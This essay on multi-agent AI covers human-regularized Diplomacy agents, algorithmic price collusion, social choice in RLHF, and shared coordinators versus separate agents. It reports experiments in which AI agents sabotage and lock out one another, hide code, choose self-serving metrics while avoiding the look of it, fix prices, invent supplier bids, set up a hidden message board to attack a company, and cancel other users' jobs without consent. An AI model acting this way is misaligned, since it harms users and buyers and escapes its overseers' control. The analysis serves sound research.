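If a game has many equilibria and the other players are people, an agent needs to find one that suits people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, start from an "anchor" policy τᵢ, a neural network trained to imitate human moves. Each player then maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ Σ πᵢ(a) log(πᵢ(a) / τᵢ(a)),

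where the sum runs over player i's actions. The first term is the expected reward. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if πᵢ equals the anchor and grows as the two move apart. The weight λ sets the price of departing from human play. If the other policies are fixed and action a has expected reward Q(a), the best choice is to make πᵢ(a) proportional to

τᵢ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

With a very large λ, the player copies people. As λ shrinks towards zero, it takes the most rewarding action among those to which the anchor gives some probability.

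The voting game shows how the penalty can select an equilibrium. Suppose people vote 0 nine times in ten. Against two such people, always voting 0 earns an average of 0.08 and always voting 1 earns −0.72, so a learner that settles on the wrong equilibrium pays heavily. Now let three learners train together with this anchor, each voting 1 with probability q. Voting 1 earns 2q − 1 more than voting 0, so at an equilibrium of the penalised game

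q/(1 − q) = (1/9) · exp((2q − 1)/λ).

With λ = 0.1, this equation still has a solution with q above 0.999, in which everyone votes against the human habit because everyone else does. With λ = 0.2, that solution disappears, and the only remaining one has q below 0.001. The learners then follow the human convention more consistently than people do. If λ is very large, q returns to about 0.1 and the learners just imitate people.

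Jacob and colleagues measured a similar effect in no-press Diplomacy, where they applied the penalty while the agent planned its moves. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted human orders more accurately than search without a penalty. Staying closer to human play therefore raised the agent's own score, at least against opponents that imitated people.

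### Diplodocus and Cicero

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the next step, an agent called Diplodocus trained with the penalty included in self-play itself. Diplodocus models the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some close to the human anchor and some more intent on reward. It therefore expects fairly human behaviour from others, but uses a low λ for its own moves so that it can respond with few restrictions.

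Two versions of the agent, trained with different ranges of λ, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. DORA also took part, as did BRBot, which had learned an approximate best response to the human-imitating policy. In a separate test, the agents played against a pool of other programs, most of them built on models of human play.

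| Agent | Score among people | Score among programs |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 13% |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. The standard errors in the tournament were about 4 percentage points, so, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly separate it from BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. One expert who reviewed DORA's games noted that it attacked too many neighbours at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

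BRBot's weaker results show a problem with aiming for a best response to a population. The agent can only respond to a model of that population, and imitation models blunder more often than the people they imitate. A policy that learns to exploit these blunders will do worse against real opponents than against the model. Diplodocus trained against stronger models of human play, which choose moves partly for their expected reward.

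*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, which extended the approach to the full game, with negotiation. Cicero combines a planner of this kind with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. Cicero's anchor depends on the conversation as well as the board. If an ally promises to withdraw a fleet, Cicero raises the predicted probability of that withdrawal, but also takes account of what the ally would gain by breaking the promise. It then chooses its orders and writes messages that fit its plan.

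Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored an average of 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Negotiation periods lasted only five minutes, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Cicero also considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves, without modelling how a message might affect its relationship with another player later in the game.

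### Good among these people

The penalty lets designers aim for a high score among players like those in the data, a target they can reach and test. DORA's training had no such reference point, and nothing in it favoured an equilibrium that people use. However, a high score then has meaning only relative to the population. Diplodocus's designers avoided relying on head-to-head results when they evaluated it, because an agent can do well against imitators and badly against everyone else. They used a mixed pool of programs instead, but a different choice of pool could have changed the ranking.

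An agent meant to play with a different population needs a different anchor. Cicero's designers had 125,261 games from a single website. Players with other habits, such as a club whose members punish every betrayal, would require new data and probably new training. If a population has no record of play, as with a newly released kind of software agent, designers cannot build the anchor by imitation.

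The population can also change in response to the agent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from professional Diplomacy players, who describe Diplodocus making moves that experienced people learn to avoid and credit it with raising the level of play. If people adopt those moves, an anchor trained on older games matches their play less closely.

Anonymity also protected the agents. The organisers of the Diplodocus tournament hid every player's identity partly because people might otherwise have joined forces to eliminate the program, since a known machine is an easy common target for the other six players. No policy for a single power can guarantee a good score against such an alliance. The published results therefore apply to games in which people do not know which player is the machine, and they may not hold for a product that has to identify itself.

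General-purpose language models can now fill all seven seats. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests each model as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model, in 20 games with negotiation. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 scored highest. With negotiation, o3 led by 0.65 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). Without negotiation, its lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). One model's advantage over another may therefore depend on whether the players can talk, but 20 games per model are too few to establish this, and a lead that is not significant does not prove a tie. Using the same six opponents reduces noise, but the benchmark then measures how well a model plays France against copies of Devstral-Small. The ranking could be different against six copies of o3.

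## Three coding agents with incompatible instructions

Diplomacy players know from the start that only one of them can win outright, but software agents may not know that their goals conflict when several people give them incompatible instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, created such a conflict on purpose in an experiment it describes in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

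### Four ways to end a conflict

Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine, and a fourth machine ran an application's Python backend. Anthropic told each copy to migrate the backend to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript) without telling it about the others. The copies had administrator rights, so they could change one another's access. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

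With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. They shut down one another's programs, blocked accounts and disguised some of their own code. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

- **Force:** one agent locks the others out.
- **Passivity:** all agents but one give up.
- **Truce:** all agents agree on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
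- **Not settled:** the conflict continues until time runs out.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

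The 98% figure reflects only how episodes ended. In some episodes with the two Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic counted these as truces. Anthropic concluded that the ability to resolve conflicts does not simply rise with other capabilities, because a more capable agent can also use force sooner.

Anthropic says a real event inspired the design, but the researchers chose the conflicting tasks and granted the administrator rights. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, therefore treats it as a stress test and warns against using the 98% to predict what happens in ordinary use. The experiment also covers only one company's models.

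### Why more capability does not help

The program on the fourth machine can end up in only one language. Suppose an agent's reward is 1 if that language is the one it was told to use and 0 otherwise. The total reward, or welfare, is then 1 if any agent completes a migration and 0 if none does. Every completed migration is Pareto optimal and has the same welfare, so neither criterion favours one language over another. A better programmer may finish sooner but can't raise the total above 1.

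Each agent can therefore only win, yield, agree on a procedure with the others, or ask a human. Only the last option can change the task. By asking, the agents might learn that the three users want separate copies of the program, or that two of them don't care much about the language, which they can't discover by working harder on the migration. A single coordinator could also have chosen one language before work began.

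This analysis uses instructions in place of reward functions, but instructions are less precise. An instruction to migrate a program to Go does not specify how bad a half-finished migration is, or how much damage to other people's work is acceptable. Anthropic gives the example of a request to buy shoes, which implies a size and a budget that the user never states. Without numerical rewards for the possible outcomes, nobody can calculate an agent's best response or check whether a truce is a Nash equilibrium.

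The 0-or-1 reward also leaves out harms that all three users share. Each of them loses if the agents spend four hours sabotaging a working program, so the situation resembles the doorway more than the soccer game. The agents' training also affects how they respond to their instructions. Anthropic trains its models to avoid harm and to defer to people in some situations, and three copies of one model share the effects of that training. An agent that stands down may be acting on it, even though standing down earns 0 in the simple model. The truces are good evidence about the habits that one company's training produced, but we can infer little from them about what agents from three different companies would do.

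### A contest with a chosen metric

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to compare the program's performance in each language and let the winner keep the codebase. In one of these episodes, the agent assigned to Rust proposed an objective test after reasoning that Rust would probably win it. It privately called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and noted that it should not appear to be picking a metric to suit itself. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up their users' tasks, although nothing forced them to honour the result. In the catering study, by contrast, many customers broke their contracts once the food had arrived.

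An objective test can still be a partial one. Suppose the three versions rank as follows.

| Metric | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests handled per second | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Time needed to build the program | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Code shared with the website | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Anyone could verify these measurements, but each produces a different winner. Adding up the ranks would favour Go, but someone would have to defend giving the metrics equal weight. The agents now disagreed about which metric to use instead of which language. The choice of metric decides the winner, much as the choice of bargaining solution decided who got what in the B-or-S game.

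A lottery would have given each user a one-in-three chance without favouring the agent that proposed it, but performance, which may matter to all three users, would have played no part in the choice. A contest makes sense if they all want the fastest program. If one of them asked for Go because the staff already know it, a speed benchmark doesn't measure what that user needs.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the contest left two of the three users without what they had asked for, but any completed migration would have done that. The stronger objection is that the agents made the decision themselves when they could have asked the users, who alone knew why they had chosen their languages.

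### Sellers that agree at the buyers' expense

In another experiment from the same report, the people who stood to lose had no agents working for them, unlike the users in the migration experiment. Three to eight Claude agents sold the same product. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit.

In Bertrand competition, the standard theory of such markets, buyers go to the cheapest seller. Whenever the price is above cost, a seller can win the whole market by charging slightly less than its rivals, so in a single round the price falls to roughly 10. Anthropic found that agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list of offers. The explicit agreement is clear evidence of collusion, but the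 matching prices are weaker evidence because competing sellers of identical goods would also all charge the same price, equal to cost.

Permanent retaliation can sustain collusion, as it sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If n sellers split a total profit of Π equally in each round, and one that undercuts earns almost Π once and nothing afterwards, keeping to the high price is at least as good when

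Π / (n(1 − γ)) ≥ Π,

which simplifies to γ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2, and eight need at least 7/8. A larger number of sellers makes collusion harder but does not rule it out.

If welfare counts only the selling agents' returns, the monopoly price maximises it. Suppose buyers want 20 − p units at price p. At a price of 10, they buy 10 units, which are worth 50 more to them than they pay. At the monopoly price of 15, they buy 5 units and gain only 12.5, while the sellers make a profit of 25. Buyers lose 37.5 from collusion, more than the 25 the sellers gain, so a designer who counted both groups would choose a price of 10. The learning methods that help agents out of a social dilemma would help these sellers reach 15.

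### Learning to collude without talking

Reinforcement learners can reach such agreements without any language. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had pairs of Q-learners sell slightly different products. Each learner chose among 15 prices, remembered only the previous round's prices and had a discount factor of 0.95. The learners could not communicate and knew nothing about the market in advance. Calvano and colleagues measured their success as

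(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. The learners reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on how fast they learned and how much they explored.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether prices were high only because the learners had failed to find a profitable price cut. They forced one trained seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller then cut its price too, and both climbed back to their old prices, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the seller that made it. Learners with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, set almost competitive prices. Collusion weakened with more sellers but did not vanish, with a score of 0.64 for three sellers and 0.56 for four.

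The learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, too many for most real businesses. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that this limitation led Fish and colleagues to test language models, which need no such training, and they also found high prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, then examined how well the result holds when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and told "patient" sellers to care about long-run profit.

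| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or learning method weakened collusion, but a difference in ability did not. When a larger model was paired with a smaller one, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level. Five sellers barely colluded, whereas Anthropic reported collusion in groups of three to eight. Anthropic's sellers all ran on Claude models and had a private channel or a public list of everyone's offers to help them.

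Prices also depend on what a seller can observe. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical products. Language models that set a price every round, using a full history that included the rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves. Models that updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, using a summary of past results, moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time in a related market, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history had the largest effects. Inspecting the model and its prompt could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

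Collusion can also develop quickly. In one run, Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it otherwise. The model matched the program's price from the third round on, and both reached the highest allowed price in round 21.

### Does less conflict mean more collusion?

A truce over a codebase and a price agreement are both settlements that agents reach among themselves, so training that makes agents better at one might make them better at the other. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) that efforts to prevent conflict, collusion and miscoordination pull training in different directions. Agents that learn to work under a coordinator may become too ready to follow other agents, while those that learn to compete may exploit and threaten their rivals.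 Agents that learn to resist manipulation may also continue their own task when they should stop.

The evidence for the first risk comes mainly from an incident in which OpenAI agents, during a security evaluation, set up a hidden message board and attacked the company Hugging Face. Some of them justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing it. OpenAI believes training agents to serve under a coordinator played an important role. But Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weakened refusals, and that outside investigations are still under way.

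A change in Anthropic's training offers a more direct test of the other two. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. According to the *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 4.8, this training inadvertently contributed to dishonesty, so the company removed it. Both models ran a vending-machine business for a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs. Each started with $500, and they finished with these balances.

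| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Andon Labs found no clear cases of the earlier misconduct in Opus 4.8's runs, but the model was easier to cheat and negotiated worse deals. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high. This fits Anderson's argument, since the same change made the model both more honest and more gullible. But the balances overstate what that change cost, because the two models differ in other ways and some of the losses came from mismanagement, such as leaving the machine mostly empty.

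Anderson writes that the bad behaviours disappeared once Anthropic removed the training, but some collusion remained. In other business simulations by Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs, according to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Claude Fable 5 did so in 9 of 12, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. With only 12 runs each, two equally collusive models would show a gap this large about one time in ten.

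Less conflict between agents can also be worse for others. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes a model that set a record on the vending benchmark while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. A seller that breaks a truce over prices betrays its rivals, but its customers may pay less. An agent that always kept its agreements would work better with other agents in a shared codebase, but it would also be more reliable at fixing prices with competitors.

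Designers have other tools besides training, and some avoid the trade-off. Hiding rivals' prices makes collusion harder without affecting how agents behave in a shared codebase. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5-mini responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion, and an owner can give those instructions to pricing agents alone. An owner who profits from high prices has little reason to use either measure, so a regulator or the marketplace operator might have to require them.

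Miscoordination can also be remedied without making agents more deferential. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave language-model agents one job each and a choice of two servers. In the last round of one test, nine jobs remained, and server A could process six and server B two. The agents had just received a record showing that A was working again. In all 24 runs where Claude Haiku 5.5 knew that such a recovery would last, all nine agents chose A, completing six jobs when eight were possible. This was not an equilibrium, because each agent had a two-in-three chance at A and any one of them could have guaranteed its job by switching to B.

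In another test, Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents numbers without explaining what they were for. When every agent in a group had a different number, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents spread out over the two servers and completed more jobs. They exchanged no messages, so they did not need a private channel like the one Anthropic's sellers used to fix prices. But rival bidders could also use distinct numbers to take turns winning contracts at inflated prices.

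## One policy for several owners

Owners willing to share can replace their separate agents with one system that serves them all, which avoids fights like the one over the codebase. The system's policy has no other learners to respond to, but its designer still has to decide what it should maximise.

### Weighted sums

Suppose a bakery and a florist share a delivery robot. They are considering four delivery plans, and the table gives the return each shop expects from each plan.

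| Plan | Bakery | Florist |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery orders first | 10 | 1 |
| Nearest address first | 7 | 6 |
| Alternate between the shops | 4 | 7 |
| Florist orders first | 1 | 9 |

If the robot has to pick one plan, all four are Pareto optimal. If it can also choose between plans at random, alternating is no longer Pareto optimal, because a coin toss between "nearest address first" and "florist orders first" gives the bakery the same average of 4 as alternating does and gives the florist a higher average, 7.5.

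Randomising also makes the set of achievable returns convex. If the robot can achieve two pairs of returns, it can achieve any point on the line between them by choosing randomly between the two policies with suitable probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, use this to show that, if the owners share the same beliefs, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their returns, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A Pareto optimal point lies on the edge of the convex set, so a straight line can touch the set there without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with only positive weights is Pareto optimal.

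As in the doorway example, fixed weights turn the problem into a single-agent one. The reward function here is wR_B + (1 − w)R_F, where w is the bakery's weight. The robot puts the florist first if w is below 1/3 and the bakery first if w is above 5/8. In between, it goes to the nearest address.

The conflict is now about the value of w, but the scale of the rewards also affects which plan is chosen. With equal weights, "nearest address first" has the highest total, 13. Multiplying all the bakery's rewards by 10 does not change how the bakery ranks the plans, but the totals become 101, 76, 47 and 19, so the robot puts the bakery first. This has the same effect as raising w from 1/2 to 10/11.

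The reduction to a single agent also requires the owners to discount the future at the same rate. If the bakery's discount factor is 0.9 and the florist's is 0.5, the bakery's weight relative to the florist's is about 357 times larger for rewards ten steps away than for immediate ones, so the combined reward depends on time as well as state. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) states the general result in its title.

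The criterion must be linear too. *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (Röpke, 2023) gives the example of a coin toss between the payoffs (2, 0) and (0, 2). The expected payoffs are 1 and 1, so their product is 1, but the product of the actual payoffs is always 0. A designer who wants the Nash bargaining solution therefore cannot simply use the product as the reward.

### Harsanyi's theorem

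The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known argument for weighted sums in 1955. Suppose that every owner and the shared system rank lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, and that the system is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all the owners are. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the owners' utility functions, plus a constant. The indifference condition means that the system's evaluation of a lottery depends only on the owners' expected utilities. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so this dependence must also be linear. The weights are positive if the system also prefers any lottery that some owners prefer and none oppose.

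The theorem does not determine the weights. An owner's choices among lotteries determine that owner's utility function except for its zero point and unit, so any comparison between the bakery's gains and the florist's must be based on something other than those choices.

Rescaling each shop's returns, so that its worst plan counts as 0 and its best as 1, doesn't avoid the problem, because adding a plan nobody would choose can change which plan has the highest total. With the original four plans, "nearest address first" has the highest total, 1.29. Suppose there is a fifth plan, in which the robot wrecks the bakery's oven, with returns of −90 for the bakery and 1 for the florist. This plan widens the bakery's range from 9 to 100, which shrinks the rescaled differences between the bakery's other plans. "Florist orders first" then has the highest total, 1.91, against about 1.6 for "nearest address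 first".

### Owners with different beliefs

Fixed weights can fail if the owners disagree about how likely each outcome is. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

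If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. But no fixed weights produce it, because the robot gives Bob the cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, gives it to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and halves it in between, whatever the colour. Critch and Russell show that breaking ties by colour at 1/3 or 2/3 does not produce the policy either.

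A Pareto optimal policy instead has to shift weight towards the owner whose predictions come true. After observations o and actions a, it maximises

w₁ P₁(o | a) E₁[U₁] + w₂ P₂(o | a) E₂[U₂],

where Pⱼ(o | a) is the probability that owner j gave to those observations, and Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is the return that owner j would now expect. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. The weights change as probabilities do in Bayesian updating, as if the robot were working out which owner's model of the world is correct.

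Desai and colleagues tested this on a grid with two goals. Owner 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. Owner 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five fails. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied owner 2's relative weight by 0.8, so eight of them reduced it to about 17% of its starting value. When moves could fail, the first failure cut owner 1's weight to zero, because owner 1 had considered failure impossible.

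It is less clear that owners should want such a policy. Alice and Bob each accept the bet because they think the other is wrong. If the true probability that the cake looks red is q, Alice averages 30q and Bob averages 30(1 − q), for a total of 30. Halving the cake always gives a total of 40. If q is between 1/3 and 2/3, both would have averaged more with half.

The losing owner also has a reason to withdraw once the evidence arrives. Critch and Russell hope that such policies could persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own. They acknowledge that this works only if the owners still honour the agreement after losing their bets.

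### Reward models for people who disagree

Designers often know what people choose but not their reward functions. Developers of language models commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses. A reward model learns to give each response y a score r(y), so that the predicted probability that a person prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. A single reward model combines the judgements of people who disagree, which makes it a kind of voting method.

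*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10), and C to A (15–8). Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which every option loses to another.

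Arrow's impossibility theorem, from 1951, shows that the problem is general. It concerns methods that turn any combination of rankings of three or more options, from a finite number of people, into one consistent group ranking. No such method meets all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how people order those two. (This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, though it differs from Nash's axiom of the same name.)
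- There is no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Reward models violate the second condition. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by total wins (25 for C, 24 for B and 20 for A). B ranks above A, but A would rank above B if C were removed. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a common way around Arrow's theorem is to settle for the set of Pareto optimal options. In this example, that set includes every option, because each one is somebody's favourite.

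The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that some voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship. It applies to rules that accept any rankings and pick a single winner without randomising, where at least three options can win. For example, if the option with the most first places wins, B wins with nine. But the four voters who rank C first and B last could gain by putting A first, which would make A win.

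A common reply to Arrow is that his theorem covers only rankings. If people instead rate the options on a scale where a point means the same for everyone, adding up the ratings meets all three conditions. Ratings can also carry information that comparisons leave out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two policies, one better on a first prompt and the other on a second. Two people can agree on the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then prefer different policies but make identical comparisons, so no algorithm that uses only the comparisons can pick the right policy for both.

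The reply is correct, but it assumes that we can compare one person's points with another's, which was the difficulty with the bakery's units. Ratings also do not remove the incentive to lie. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any deterministic procedure, whatever people submit. For example, someone whose honest ratings are 6 and 4 may gain by reporting 10 and 0.

### Raising the worst-off group

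Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tested how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of its choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. They also proved a lower bound on a group's loss, and this bound rises as the group becomes smaller and more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result for single reward models, though any single policy has to disappoint someone when groups want different responses.

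Their method trains a separate reward model for each group without knowing who belongs to which. It assigns each person to the model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains the models, and repeats. The language model then trains, at each step, on the rewards of whichever group is currently worst off. In three tests, the second group preferred the resulting responses to those of the original model 56% to 60% of the time. With a single reward model, that share was 45% to 46% when the group was outnumbered ten to one and 52% to 54% when the groups were equally large.

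But identifying the worst-off group requires a further choice about how to compare the groups' scores. The reward models predict choices from differences in score, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the group look better off. The method also uses weights implicitly, since *MPO* (2025) shows that maximising the lowest reward is the same as maximising a weighted sum with the least favourable weights. For the two shops, the best policy by this standard goes to the nearest address with probability 8/9 and puts the florist first otherwise, so each shop gets about 6.33. This policy also maximises the weighted sum that gives the florist twice the bakery's weight.

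In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) found that the method works poorly for small minorities, whose reward models have little data to learn from. Their version learns common features from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's own data only to weight those features. In a film-review task where the minority supplied 1% of the data, the minority's average score rose from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a policy trained on the true rewards. In a maths task, the new method did better when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but worse at 15% and 20%. *APPA* (2026) gives every group a weight that changes during training, because focusing on one group at a time ignores the others.

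### One coordinator or one agent each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested whether people do better with a shared agent in practice. They ran five language models in 77 scenarios across four environments:

- **API key:** 4 to 16 researchers have computing jobs that share a budget too small for all of them.
- **Merge queue:** four developers want their fixes in a release, but the shared test machines cannot check every fix in time.
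- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments in a full calendar, so someone has to move a routine patient.
- **Personal assistant:** 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has made a specific request.

In each scenario, either one coordinator served all users or each user had a separate agent. The table compares coordinators with teams whose agents could message each other. It gives the share of the best achievable value for the first two environments. For the clinic, it gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked.

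| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |
| Clinic, all facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |

In the personal assistant environment, coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams. Without messages, teams rarely honoured it, and in the API key environment they achieved only 7% (Opus 5) and 2% (Sonnet 5) of the best value.

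The causes varied by environment. In the API key environment, most agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the merge queue, teams put 19% to 49% of pairs of fixes in order of value, while coordinators did so for 97% to 100%. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams often had the information but did not act on it. When the facts came in over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all of them for 80% of the patients the team failed. In the personal assistant environment, messages often arrived too late. Teams nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had reached that agent's context by checkout in only 47% to 67% of cases.

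Most of these failures are miscoordination, which can also happen when agents share a reward. But there was also some conflict, with GPT and Qwen agents cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Opus 5 agents never did this. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario, so the group score leaves out some things users would care about.

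In the API key environment, teams beat coordinators in three to seven of 25 scenarios for every model except Opus 5. In the clinic, GPT-5.6-terra teams almost matched their coordinator when all the facts came in one call (89.6% against 89.9%).

Better instructions also helped teams a lot. Clinic teams told to insist on same-day bookings and to act on second-hand information reached 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, compared with 84% and 74% for the coordinators. In the API key environment, Claude teams of four and eight overtook the coordinator when they had a lead agent that ranked jobs strictly by value. The coordinators did not get the same advice, so these results are good evidence that teams can improve, but not that they are better than coordinators.

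### Privacy, power and honesty

A coordinator needs more information than any separate agent does. In one of the food orders, each separate agent could read only its own user's notes, while the coordinator could read everyone's, including a colleague's diagnosis of coeliac disease. That may be acceptable among colleagues ordering dinner, but rival companies would have to reveal their costs and plans to the coordinator. If they sell in the same market, they would also be forming a cartel by letting a shared agent set their prices.

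Whoever instructs the coordinator also controls the weights. In the API key and merge queue environments, Paliskara and colleagues assigned a value to each piece of work. Rescoring the results with 1,000 other sets of values that kept the same order of priority barely changed the number of scenarios the coordinator won. But someone still had to decide that evidence for a product launch matters more than routine checks. Inside one company, a manager can make that decision and already has access to most of the data, so the case for a coordinator is strongest there. Independent owners would have to agree on who decides.

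They would also have to report their interests honestly. In one API key scenario, a user volunteers that his jobs are routine, and another says hers can wait until Friday. The researchers wrote these messages, and real users who knew the coordinator ranked jobs by importance would have a reason to be less candid. If the bakery exaggerates its rewards tenfold, it gets 10 instead of 7, and the florist has to exaggerate as well just to restore the original plan.

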